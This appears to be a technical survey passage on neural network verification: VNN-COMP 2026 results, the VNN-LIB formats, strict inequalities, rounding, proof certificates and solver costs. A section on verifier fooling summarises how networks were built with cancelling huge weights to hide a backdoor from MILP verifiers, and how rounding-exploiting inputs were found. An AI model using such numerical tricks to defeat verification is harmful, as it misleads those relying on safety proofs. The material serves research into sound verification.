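VNN-COMP 2026 tested support for relational queries with two new benchmarks, "monotonic ACAS Xu" and "isomorphic ACAS Xu", each with 50 instances. Both exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0. The report by Ladner and colleagues doesn't specify which inputs and outputs the properties compare, because the proposers had not yet sent descriptions. The names suggest that the first benchmark tests whether single networks are monotonic and the second compares networks with the same structure. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the keyword `isomorphic-to` declares that two networks have the same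 structure.

Of the 13 verifiers in the competition, five solved at least one of these instances. For comparison, the last column shows how many of the 186 instances they solved in the benchmark based on the original ten properties:

| Verifier | Isomorphic: proved | Isomorphic: refuted | Monotonic: refuted | Original: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 50 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 50 | 186 |
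| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 50 | 186 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 47 | 184 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 | 50 | 177 |

All 50 monotonicity properties were false. The benchmark therefore shows that verifiers can find pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity, but not how hard monotonicity is to prove. The violations do not necessarily mean that the networks are unsafe, since none of the original ten properties requires the networks' scores to be monotone.

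The isomorphic benchmark is a better test of whether verifiers can prove properties. PyRAT, Vibecheck and CORA solved nearly all the original instances but only 64% to 80% of the isomorphic ones, with a similar average time limit of about 100 seconds. A drop is expected if the isomorphic queries contain twice as many ReLUs, although the properties differ too. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 isomorphic instances, so proofs are still possible with a second copy of a network this size.

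## What can the shared input format express?

A verifier can check a property only if the user can write it in a format the tool accepts. Many verifiers use VNN-LIB, which has limits beyond those of SMT and MILP.

### A query without a network

In *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification* (2023), Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues proposed VNN-LIB as a common standard because the lack of one made it hard to share benchmarks, reproduce results and use tools across domains. VNN-COMP had already adopted a preliminary version of VNN-LIB.

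VNN-LIB 1.0 uses the bracketed syntax of SMT-LIB, in which the operator comes before its arguments. The earlier query about the toy network, which asks whether the outputs can fall into either of two forbidden groups, looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 -2.0))
(assert (<= X_0 2.0))

(assert (or
  (and (>= Y_0 1.5)  (<= Y_1 0.5))
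  (and (<= Y_0 0.25) (>= Y_1 0.5))))
```

Numbering starts at 0, so X_0 is the input x, and Y_0 and Y_1 are the outputs y1 and y2. All the assertions must hold at once, so the file describes a counterexample, such as x = −2.

A VNN-LIB query omits the lines that defined h1 and h2 in the SMT formula. The network is in a separate file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a standard format for trained models, and each verifier translates that file in its own way. An SMT solver can write each ReLU as an "or", a MILP solver can use big-M constraints, and bound propagation needs neither. So although VNN-LIB looks like SMT, verifiers don't have to use an SMT solver. The tools in VNN-COMP 2026 included NeuralSAT, which uses DPLL(T), several verifiers based on bound propagation or zonotopes, and SobolBox, which samples inputs and treats the network as a black box. SobolBox uses the SMT solver Z3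 only to extract the input bounds from the query.

The competition allows less than the syntax does. According to Ladner and colleagues, the precondition and postcondition of its specifications are each a disjunction of conjunctions. The toy query and the queries for all ten ACAS Xu properties have this form. The query about ten permitted rectangles would first have to be expanded into up to about a million conjunctions. An atom that contains both an input and an output, such as y1 ≥ x + 3, fits in neither the precondition nor the postcondition.

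Files can also get very long, because VNN-LIB 1.0 has no variables for whole vectors or images. In an example from Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness query for a network with 792 inputs takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Declaring each input and setting its two bounds takes 2,376 lines alone. The person writing the file also has to negate the property by hand. If they forget, the verifier reports "satisfiable" as soon as it finds one input that behaves correctly.

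### Did version 1.0 include arithmetic?

The ACAS Xu queries only compare a variable with a constant or with another variable. A condition such as 2·WL + SL ≤ 3·COC also needs multiplication and addition, and the sources disagree about whether VNN-LIB 1.0 supported them. Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 couldn't specify properties with linear arithmetic constraints. Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0, and the grammar of 2.0 includes addition, subtraction and multiplication.

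Ladner and colleagues cite Cordeiro and colleagues for the gaps in VNN-LIB 1.0. But the cited paper classifies VNN-LIB as a subset of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic in SMT-LIB, and doesn't list arithmetic among the missing features.

The most likely explanation is that the language had linear arithmetic but many tools couldn't read it, so a benchmark meant to run on every tool had to avoid sums. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers ended up with incompatible variants. The Python package *vnnlib* aims to cover more of the language than the example parser that Stan Bak wrote for VNN-COMP, and its developers write in the documentation that this extra coverage slows the parsing of some large files. A team could therefore follow the example parser and still miss part of the language.

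Linear real arithmetic excludes products of two variables, so by Cordeiro and colleagues' classification these products are new in version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues also list non-linear operations among that version's improvements. Version 1.0 already needed a multiplication sign for terms such as 2·WL, so the two versions can have the same operations even if only 2.0 allows v·v.

### Putting the requirement into the network

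If the format or the tools don't support a condition, authors can add layers to the network that compute it. Bunel and colleagues do this for "and" and "or" with minimum and maximum units, and other layers can do it for arithmetic.

LinearizeNN, a benchmark by Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak, uses this method for a relation between inputs and outputs. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and a piecewise-linear model approximates the network. The question is whether the approximation error stays within given limits. In each region of the input space, the property is

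A·x + b + l ≤ y ≤ A·x + b + u,

where y is the network's output, A and b define the local linear model, and l and u are the limits on the error. In linear real arithmetic and in MILP, this is a pair of ordinary linear constraints. But both contain inputs as well as outputs, and the benchmark's designers explain that VNN-LIB's limitations led them to change the network. They added a skip connection, which carries the input values past the intermediate layers to the output, and then a linear layer that forms the equation for the local model.

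For example, to ask whether the toy network can produce y1 ≥ x + 3, one adds an output s = y1 − x and asks whether s ≥ 3 is possible. The input x = −2 is a solution, since s = 2 − (−2) = 4. The added layer is linear, so it adds no "or" to the SMT encoding and no binary variable to the MILP encoding. In 2026, nine tools got full marks on LinearizeNN's 60 instances.

The ml4acopf benchmark calculates constraint violations inside the network because VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions. The first part of the network uses only weighted sums and ReLUs. It predicts solutions to the AC optimal power flow problem, which is to choose generator outputs and voltages that meet demand within a power grid's physical limits. The second part uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to calculate how badly the prediction violates the grid's constraints, such as the limits on generators and transmission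 lines. The query is then simply whether the violation can exceed a threshold when the loads are close to a case with a known solution.

This gets around the format, but the solver still has to handle the sines and cosines. A verifier for piecewise-linear networks can't accept the file, and an ordinary MILP encoding can only approximate these functions. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40. No other tool solved more than 19.

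DNNF, an earlier tool by Shriver and colleagues, and Agate, which David Shriver entered in the 2026 competition, both convert properties into parts of networks automatically. Agate builds a single model from a network and a VNN-LIB query, and that model expresses whether the query has a solution. DNNF uses a similar transformation but leaves the problem in several parts.

The advantage is that the algorithm behind the transformation needs no property language. Agate looks for counterexamples with a simple adversarial attack and tries to prove the property with interval bounds, splitting the input range where necessary. Both methods work on any model whose operators Agate supports, whatever property the model contains. Agate scored zero in the competition, but the score is weak evidence about the approach, because a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid.

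### When the verified file isn't the deployed one

After such a change, the verifier checks a larger file that contains a copy of the deployed network. The result applies to the real system only if the copy is accurate and the added layers compute what their author intended.

Suppose someone adds the output s = y1 − x to the toy network but accidentally sets the weight of x to 0. The new output is then y1, which never exceeds 2, so the query s ≥ 3 has no solution. The verifier correctly proves that s stays below 3 in this file, and the user wrongly concludes that y1 always stays below x + 3. There is no counterexample to inspect, and a better verifier would return the same answer. Catching such an error requires testing the added layers separately, for example against an independent calculation of y1 − x.

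A false counterexample is easier to notice, but only if someone runs it on the original network. VNN-COMP evaluates counterexamples on the benchmark's ONNX file. This shows whether the counterexample holds for that file, but it can't reveal a mistake in layers the benchmark's author added.

Sometimes a benchmark replaces the whole network with one that verifiers can handle more easily. The NN4Sys benchmark includes learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Because verifiers don't support this switch well, the designers trained a single larger network for the benchmark. A proof about that network doesn't apply to the original tree, even if both perform the same task.

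Cordeiro and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call the *implementation gap*, in networks that nobody has deliberately changed. Verifiers read ONNX, but developers usually train and run networks in other software. Conversion to ONNX is still largely manual and unverified, and there is no translation from the verified file back to the original implementation. The ONNX documentation doesn't define some operators mathematically, so it doesn't establish what a correct conversion is. It describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence.

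The software that runs the network can also fuse layers or choose among several algorithms for the same operation. The network is only one part of a product, and a proof about the ONNX file doesn't cover the other parts. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a measured 6% difference in accuracy for a complete image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise and image processing.

### Version 2.0

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new standard in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its theoretical foundations in May 2026. Queries in this version can refer to several networks directly, so their authors no longer have to merge the files. The earlier query about whether the toy output y2 is monotone becomes:

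```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A real [1])
  (declare-output B real [2]))

(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  C real [1])
  (declare-output D real [2]))

(assert (>= A[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= C[0] 2.0))
(assert (> B[1] D[1]))
```

A complete file also starts with a version line. Here A is the smaller input and C the larger one, and B[1] and D[1] are the two values of y2. The word `real` means the verifier should treat the network as a function on real numbers. The line `(equal-to f)` means both declarations refer to the same model file, so a verifier can reuse bounds from one copy for the other.

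The same notation can describe a controller over several steps. In the earlier example, the next state was the current state minus half of y1. Replacing `(<= A[0] C[0])`, the assertion that links the two inputs, with

```
(assert (== C[0] (- A[0] (* 0.5 B[0]))))
```

makes the second run start from the state that the first one produces.

A declaration matches its inputs and outputs to the model's by order and doesn't name a particular ONNX file, so a query still works after someone exports the network again with different internal names. Queries can also contain values from inside the network. For the toy network, one could declare the pair (h1, h2) as a hidden value H and ask whether H[0] and H[1] can both be at least 0.5. They can't, because h1 and h2 are never positive together. Declaring a hidden value requires the name of a specific point in the ONNX file, so exporting the network again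 can break such a query.

With products of variables, the braking condition v² ≤ 10d no longer needs extra layers. If the network's inputs are v and d, it reads:

```
(assert (<= (* X[0] X[0]) (* 10.0 X[1])))
```

The grammar has no division, but this condition can be written without it as v² ≤ 10d. It also has no sines or cosines, so part of the ml4acopf calculation would still have to go into the network.

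Every variable has a numeric type and a shape. The type rules reject an index outside the declared shape and a comparison between values of different types, such as a 16-bit and a 32-bit floating-point number. In version 1.0, different parsers could handle such mistakes differently.

Formally, a query is a yes/no question about whether there are inputs to the given networks that satisfy all the assertions. Defining this precisely was difficult because ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB in terms of a *network theory*, a list of what a model format has to provide, such as its numeric types and the function that each model computes. A new ONNX version needs a new network theory, but the rules for "and", "or" and the assertions stay the same. The team also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, which checked it for internal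 consistency.

This defines a query's meaning precisely, given the meaning of the network. It doesn't give ONNX a formal semantics, so the implementation gap remains.

The format's assertions contain no quantifiers, so a query can only test whether suitable inputs exist, and the author still has to negate the property. The grammar has no "not", but this doesn't limit what it can express, since every comparison has an opposite. It also has no objective, so finding the smallest adversarial change takes a series of queries. Assertions refer to individual elements of an input, so bounds on 792 pixels still take 1,584 comparisons.

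### Adoption in 2026

In VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the format. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could handle most of the 2.0 files and fell back to the 1.0 files when they met unknown constructs. A good result in the regular track is therefore not evidence that a tool can read all of version 2.0.

Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0. They were the non-linear cruise-control benchmark, the two relational ones and "smart turn multimodal", which the competition report does not yet describe. Together they had 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. α,β-CROWN solved all 200, Vibecheck 187, PyRAT 139, CORA 79, NNV 69 and n2v 39.

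The other seven tools solved none, though not necessarily because they couldn't read the files. NeuralSAT, for example, entered only the regular track, whereas SobolBox accepts only version 1.0. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

The standard doesn't require every verifier to support every feature. For instance, a tool can report through a standard command that it accepts only queries about a single network. The maintainers of the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* run this command on each registered verifier and publish the results, so users can check whether a tool accepts products or several networks before writing a query. The results don't show how large a network the tool can handle.

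### Languages above the format

In ordinary program verification, people rarely write solver queries by hand. They write specifications in a richer language, which a compiler reduces to SMT-LIB queries for solvers such as Z3 (Daggitt, 2024). CAISAR and Vehicle similarly compile neural network specifications to VNN-LIB or to a particular verifier's own input format.

Their specifications are much shorter. In Vehicle, the condition that all pixels of an image lie between 0 and 1 is

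```
forall i j . 0 <= x ! i ! j <= 1
```

This replaces 1,568 separate bounds for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Both languages let the author define a named condition once and reuse it. They can also load a dataset, so one robustness specification covers every image in it, whereas in VNN-LIB the author would have to write out the numbers for each image.

Vehicle also handles the difference between a requirement's units and the network's input values, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the *embedding gap*. For example, the ACAS Xu properties are in feet and radians, but the networks take normalised inputs. A Vehicle specification includes the conversion, and the compiler produces the query in the network's units. With VNN-LIB alone, the user has to convert the bounds beforehand, and the file doesn't show whether the conversion was right.

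A compiler can't close this gap completely. If a network input encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the exact condition is x = 0 ∨ x = 1. With many such inputs, the disjunctions make verification require much more computation, so authors commonly write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. Proofs remain valid, but the verifier may return a counterexample such as x = 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

CAISAR builds on WhyML, an existing language for program verification, and works with many verifiers. Vehicle works with far fewer, but its type system includes the sizes of vectors and images, so it can reject a specification that expects the wrong number of pixels. It can also translate the same specification into a training objective, or pass the verified property to Agda for a proof about the larger program that uses the network. With either language, the user also has to trust the compiler.

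Cordeiro and colleagues argue that these problems belong to programming-language research as much as to solver design. They list five things a verification framework should offer: precise semantics, support for the embedding gap, support for the implementation gap, proofs that an independent program can check, and training for the property to be verified. In 2025, no tool offered all five. They would ideally have a single language for the network, its training and its specification, but consider precise interfaces between existing tools more realistic in the short term.

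Several of the paper's authors also develop Vehicle, CAISAR or VNN-LIB 2.0, so the paper is partly an argument for their own projects. But the format's development supports their criticism. Version 2.0 fixed the missing grammar and semantics, the restriction to one network and the lack of access to hidden values, but it left negation, datasets and units to whoever writes the specification or to a compiler. Solving these problems in a higher-level language keeps VNN-LIB simple enough for many verifiers to support, but a user who writes VNN-LIB by hand still has to solve them.

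## What happens to strict inequalities and rounding?

Suppose that one advisory's score y1 must never exceed another's, y2. The requirement y1 ≤ y2 allows a tie, so the query is the strict inequality y1 > y2, which MILP doesn't allow as a constraint. Encoding the query as a constraint requires replacing it with y1 ≥ y2, or with y1 ≥ y2 + ε for some small positive ε.

### Ties and margins

The toy network shows what each replacement does. Its outputs, y1 = |x| and y2 = max(0, x), are equal when x ≥ 0, and y1 is larger when x < 0.

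The property y1 ≤ y2 holds for inputs from 0 to 2. A MILP with y1 ≥ y2 still has solutions, such as x = 1, where both outputs are 1, so it gives a false alarm. With y1 ≥ y2 + 0.001, the MILP correctly has no solution.

If the input range instead starts at −0.0005, then y1 is 0.0005 and y2 is 0 at that point, so the property is false. The constraint y1 ≥ y2 + 0.001 still has no solution, so the solver wrongly reports that the property holds. The constraint y1 ≥ y2 allows the violation, but the solver may return x = 1 again, which doesn't show whether the property holds.

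In exact arithmetic, the possible errors are:

| Constraint in place of y1 > y2 | False alarms | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|
| y1 ≥ y2 − ε | ties, and inputs where y1 is lower by at most ε | none |
| y1 ≥ y2 | ties | none |
| y1 ≥ y2 + ε | none | inputs where y1 is higher by less than ε |

The top row is useful when the scores may be slightly wrong. If that MILP has no solution, y1 is always more than ε below y2, and small errors can't reverse the order. Whether an error is small depends on the network's scale. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change any advisory, but it turns a gap of 0.0005 into 0.5.

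Maximising y1 − y2, as in the earlier MILP queries, avoids having to choose ε. But a solver usually stops when its best solution and its upper bound are close together, so a proof has to rely on the upper bound. If that bound is 0.000000001, the true maximum may be 0 or slightly more.

General SMT solvers avoid this problem by treating y1 > y2 as y1 ≥ y2 + δ, where δ is a symbol for an arbitrarily small positive number. They choose a value for δ only after finding a solution.

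### Exact fractions and rounded numbers

General SMT solvers compute linear real arithmetic with exact fractions. They store each fraction as two integers of any length, such as 1 and 3 for 1/3. This makes them slower, because the integers can become very long during a simplex run. Double-precision numbers have only 53 significant bits, so the processor rounds the result of each operation to fit.

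Developers of neural network verifiers have mostly chosen speed over exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, report that all SMT-based verifiers then in use, including Reluplex, used inexact floating-point arithmetic. Other researchers had already seen Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give wrong results on large benchmarks. Because of rounding, these tools may not enforce a strict inequality in the query exactly.

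MILP solvers typically use floating-point numbers too, and they add explicit tolerances. A solution may violate a constraint by up to the feasibility tolerance, commonly 10⁻⁶ by default. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the constraint y1 ≥ y2 + ε would therefore still accept y1 = y2. The integrality tolerance, commonly 10⁻⁵, is how far a binary variable may be from 0 or 1.

A large M magnifies this second tolerance. Suppose the encoding of h1 = max(0, x) contains

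h1 ≤ M·a

with M = 1,000,000. The solver accepts a = 0.00001 as a zero, and the constraint becomes h1 ≤ 10. At x = −2, where h1 should be 0, the solver may then set h1 = 10 and report y1 = 12. With M = 2, the same binary would allow h1 to reach only 0.00002. Tight bounds therefore make a MILP more accurate as well as faster.

A leak of this kind only adds solutions, so it causes false alarms, and running the network at x = −2 shows that they are false. Rounding can also remove solutions, and then the solver returns no counterexample to check by running the network.

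### A network designed to fool the solver

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) presents networks built to cause this second kind of error. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ equals 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. If the computer subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 2020, the result is 2020.

Their simplest network sorts inputs between 0 and 1 into two classes. One of its ReLUs has two inputs with the weights ω and −ω, and a bias of 1. For part of the input range its value is

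ω − ω + 1 = 1,

which puts the input into the first class. If ω is larger than 2⁵³ and the 1 isn't the last number added, the 1 can disappear. The ReLU then seems to output 0 for every input, as if the first class were empty. The attacker's own software adds the bias last and gets the correct value. The MILP solver inside MIPVerify rearranges the sums in ways that a user can hardly control.

Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 variants with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. Every variant had inputs in both classes, but none of the three solvers ever found an input in the first class.

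Anyone inspecting the network would notice a weight of 2⁵⁴, so the large weights were also spread over 20 or 50 extra layers. With 50 layers, the average factor per layer is only about 2.1. When ω was above 2⁵⁴, all three solvers still failed every time. At exactly 2⁵⁴, all three failed on between 92% and 99% of the networks, depending on the settings.

They then used the trick as a switch in a real handwritten-digit classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the modified network shifts its answer to the next digit. Every test image is within 0.1 per pixel of an image that triggers the switch, so the correct adversarial error was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure Tjeng and colleagues obtained for the original classifier.

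Zombori and colleagues also proposed defending against the attack by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11%. The weights ω and −ω no longer cancel exactly, so in about half the cases the switch stays off permanently. In the other half it still works, but the verifier can detect it. In one such network, MIPVerify revealed the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images. The defence targets only this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

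An exact SMT solver would have kept the 1. But exact arithmetic in the verifier does not protect against rounding in the deployed network. An attacker could reverse the design so that the software running the network loses the 1 while the verifier keeps it.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Jia and Rinard showed that such differences matter even for ordinary trained networks. They took robustly trained image classifiers and looked for inputs that MIPVerify declared safe but that were close to the limit of what it could prove.

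They first changed the brightness of a test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, so that a further change of less than 10⁻⁷ would have made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find an allowed variation of this image in which the correct label had almost the smallest possible lead. Finally, they made tiny random changes to that variation, within the allowed distance, until the running network misclassified it.

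The experiment covered 32 images from each of two datasets and five ways of computing a convolution, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Of the 320 combinations, 82 produced a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of them. The attack needs an image tuned to lie at the edge, so this rate does not apply to typical inputs.

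Incomplete verifiers were harder to fool because their over-approximation acts as an unintended safety margin. CROWN, which uses bound propagation, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the tuned ones. When Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, they fooled CROWN too.

Proving a slightly stronger property than needed guards against rounding error only if the error is proven to stay within the margin. Verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 is not a guarantee, according to Jia and Rinard, because nobody has proven this for the gap, and an attacker can scale the scores. They describe MILP solvers that round every bound in the safe direction as more feasible than exact ones. The verifier would also have to allow for rounding when it computes the constants M, and the result would apply only to software whose rounding errors the analysis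 covers.

### Encoding the bits

SMT can describe the deployed computation, including its rounding. In the theory of floating-point arithmetic, each number is a sign, an exponent and a significand, and each operation includes rounding. Solvers commonly translate such formulas into Boolean circuits over the individual bits. A proof then covers the rounded computation, provided that the formula encodes the operations in the order the software performs them.

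Encoding floating-point arithmetic bit by bit takes far more constraints than encoding real arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has a 24-bit significand, so multiplying it by a weight means summing as many as 24 shifted copies of the significand, or 576 bits. For the 13,000 weights of an ACAS Xu network, that is up to about 7.5 million bits, not counting those needed to add the products together, handle exponents and round. In real arithmetic, the weighted sum for each unit is a single linear equation.

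The order of operations is also often unknown. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX doesn't specify it, and that parallel hardware can change it from run to run. Tools that verify ordinary program code could check the actual implementation, but the size and complexity of neural network code make this difficult. Automated testing currently finds more errors, but can't prove that there are none.

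Networks that compute with integers avoid many of these problems. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number overflows, and both bit-vector SMT and MILP can encode it. Ties between scores also stop being a problem, because for integer scores y1 > y2 is equivalent to y1 ≥ y2 + 1, which a MILP can encode exactly.

Jia and Rinard suggest a related method that keeps floating-point hardware but restricts the values. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the hardware's error is at most 0.004, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the correct result. The verifier's results then match the deployed network's exactly, but the network has to be trained with this restriction.

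### Permission to use real numbers

Most verifiers still treat networks as functions on real numbers, and VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this explicit in the query. Users can declare inputs and outputs with an ONNX type such as `float32`, so that comparisons and sums follow the rules of that type, or declare them all as `real`. Roy and colleagues define `real` as explicit permission to ignore the network's floating-point behaviour and an acknowledgement that the result may be unsound for the deployed network. They did not want to declare all existing real-valued solvers non-compliant.

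Under `real`, a verifier may treat the network as real-valued, so a proof can be correct even if rounding makes the deployed network misclassify an image. This does not permit mistakes in solving. MIPVerify's answer about the backdoored classifier would still be wrong, because the real-valued network has the backdoor too.

### Counterexamples at VNN-COMP 2026

Competition organisers face the same mismatch when they check counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it violated the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the relaxed one, and both could count as correct.

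The toy property that y1 ≤ 2 for inputs from −2 to 2 is true, but a solver with a tolerance of 0.0001 can accept the input x = 2.0001, where y1 is 2.0001 and exceeds the bound.

In 2026 the organisers therefore checked inputs without any tolerance, which ruled out x = 2.0001. They ran the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the outputs met the constraints exactly, the counterexample was "correct". The tolerance rule from the cruise-control benchmark applied only to outputs. If the outputs met the constraints only within that tolerance, the counterexample was "correct with tolerance". It still earned the full 10 points, but it couldn't trigger the 150-point penalty for a tool that had reported the property as proved.

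The organisers kept a tolerance for outputs because another program may compute slightly different values for a genuine counterexample near the boundary. On the toy query, a tool that submits x = 2 still gets full points, although y1 = 2 does not violate the property. The rule removes the contradiction about whether the property is true, but still allows points for a near miss. Ladner and colleagues also acknowledge that the reference run rounds, so a different version or processor might classify a borderline case differently.

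The competition has no comparable check for the answer "unsatisfiable". If tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the competition accepts the claimed proof.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also record a proof that a query has no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. Each leaf fixes some ReLUs and contains a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that combines the linear equations into an obvious contradiction.

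Take the toy query y1 ≥ 2.5, in the case where h1 is active and h2 is inactive. The equations are

```
y1 − h1 − h2 = 0
h1 − x = 0
```

and the Farkas vector (1, 1) means "add each equation once". The sum is y1 − h2 − x = 0. But y1 is at least 2.5, h2 is 0 and x is at most 2, so the left side is at least 0.5 and can't be 0. The checker needs only multiplication, addition and a comparison. It also has to confirm that every split covers both cases of a ReLU.

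The example uses y1 ≥ 2.5 because these proofs rely on non-strict bounds. With y1 > 2, the left side would exceed 0 by an arbitrarily small amount. A checker that uses exact arithmetic can confirm that contradiction, but one that rounds can't do so reliably.

Verifiers tighten thousands of bounds during a search, and storing a proof for each would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound. Some deductions use the ReLU itself, such as "if the output is at most 5, the input is at most 5". The proof stores these as lemmas, and the checker accepts a lemma only if it follows from a rule on a fixed list.

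Marabou reported 113 of the 180 ACAS Xu test queries as unsatisfiable. Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Of more than 1.46 million leaves in the proofs, 77 failed the check, across 16 of the 113 queries. The SMT solver cvc5 then showed that all 77 were unsatisfiable, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou had answered correctly on those leaves despite its faulty proofs. The proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which runs before proof recording starts, so an error there could go unnoticed.

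The checker also has to be trustworthy. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describe a replacement in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The 2024 version comes with a proof that it is sound, meaning that if it accepts a query's certificate, the query is unsatisfiable. It uses exact arithmetic, which makes it slower.

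Two papers from late 2025 extend these proofs. A proof tree can be exponentially large, but the same query can have many proofs, so *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for smaller ones. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) also uses certificates during the search. It defines a certificate as a finite object made of rational numbers, so a checker can work without rounding. A "guarded" certificate also lists the ReLU phases that the contradiction depends on, so it can justify a learned clause, such as the one that forbids h1 = x together with h2 = 0 in the toy query.

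A certificate also needs a precisely defined query to certify, which, as Roy and colleagues note, VNN-LIB 1.0 did not provide.

All these certificates concern linear constraints over real numbers. A sound, exact checker would reject any proof that the backdoored classifier is robust, because the real-valued network has counterexamples. It could still accept a robustness proof for one of Jia and Rinard's tuned images, where the label changes only because of rounding in the deployed network. Extending the proof to the deployed network requires a bound on that network's rounding error and a proof that the property holds with a margin larger than the bound.

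## What does the choice cost in solving time?

A solver proves a property only if it finishes. For the ACAS Xu properties, Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The choice between SMT and MILP explains less of that range than one might expect.

### One linear bound is already hard

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding a query about a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a solution is easy to check, and that every other problem with easily checked solutions can be translated into such a query. Checking is easy because, once we know which ReLUs are active, a single linear program can determine whether a solution with those ReLUs active exists.

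The translation can start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three parts, such as p ∨ ¬q ∨ r. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 uses networks with one hidden layer built from such formulas. One can build such a network as follows.

Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. Each clause becomes one ReLU, which for p ∨ ¬q ∨ r is

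max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r) = max(0, q − p − r).

When every input is 0 or 1, this unit outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The output y1 is 1 minus the sum of the clause units' outputs, so it equals 1 exactly when every clause is true.

Fractional inputs would break this. If every input is 0.5, every clause unit outputs 0, whatever the formula. The network therefore has two more ReLUs per variable, which compute

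max(0, p) − 2·max(0, p − 0.5).

This is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and positive in between. The output y2 is the sum of these values over all variables. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. For v variables and c clauses, the construction uses c + 2v ReLUs, the same number as in the benchmark.

Since y1 is never above 1 and y2 is never below 0, the two conditions are equivalent to y1 − y2 ≥ 1. The query then needs only one linear atom and bounds on each input, so all the difficulty in solving it comes from the ReLUs.

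SMT over linear real arithmetic and MILP are NP-complete too, so adding an "or" to the query doesn't move it into a harder complexity class. Worst-case complexity therefore gives no reason to expect either formalism to be faster, and it is little help in predicting how long a particular query will take. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright (a branch-and-bound tool from the University of Kent) solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which have up to 100 variables. NNV refuted all 50 false properties but proved none of the 50 true ones.

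### Reluplex against branch and bound

Katz and colleagues used a single very large M in their own comparison with Gurobi, so their results show little about how well MILP can perform. Bunel and colleagues later ran several methods on the same machine, giving each method one processor core, 20 GB of memory and two hours per query.

Reluplex solved 149 of 188 ACAS Xu queries (79.26%), more than any other existing method. It also beat a MILP encoding that used Gurobi and the bounds from Ehlers's relaxation. A new branch-and-bound method, BaBSB, solved 185 queries (98.40%) within one hour and matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

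This looks like a defeat for SMT, but Bunel and colleagues also show that Reluplex and Ehlers's Planet are themselves forms of branch and bound. Any such method has to decide which open case to examine next, how to split it, and how to compute bounds for it. The methods make these decisions very differently, as the average time per case on 20 of the ACAS Xu queries shows:

| Method | What it splits | Time per case |
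|---|---|---|
| BaB | the input range, along its longest side | 2.11 s |
| BaBSB | the input range, where quick bounds promise most | 1.81 s |
| reluBaB | ReLUs | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | ReLUs | 0.30 s |
| MILP with Planet's bounds | binary variables | 0.017 s |
| Planet | ReLUs | 0.0015 s |

BaBSB spends about 1,200 times as long as Planet on each case but examines far fewer cases. Choosing the split carefully reduced the number of cases to about a tenth of BaB's.

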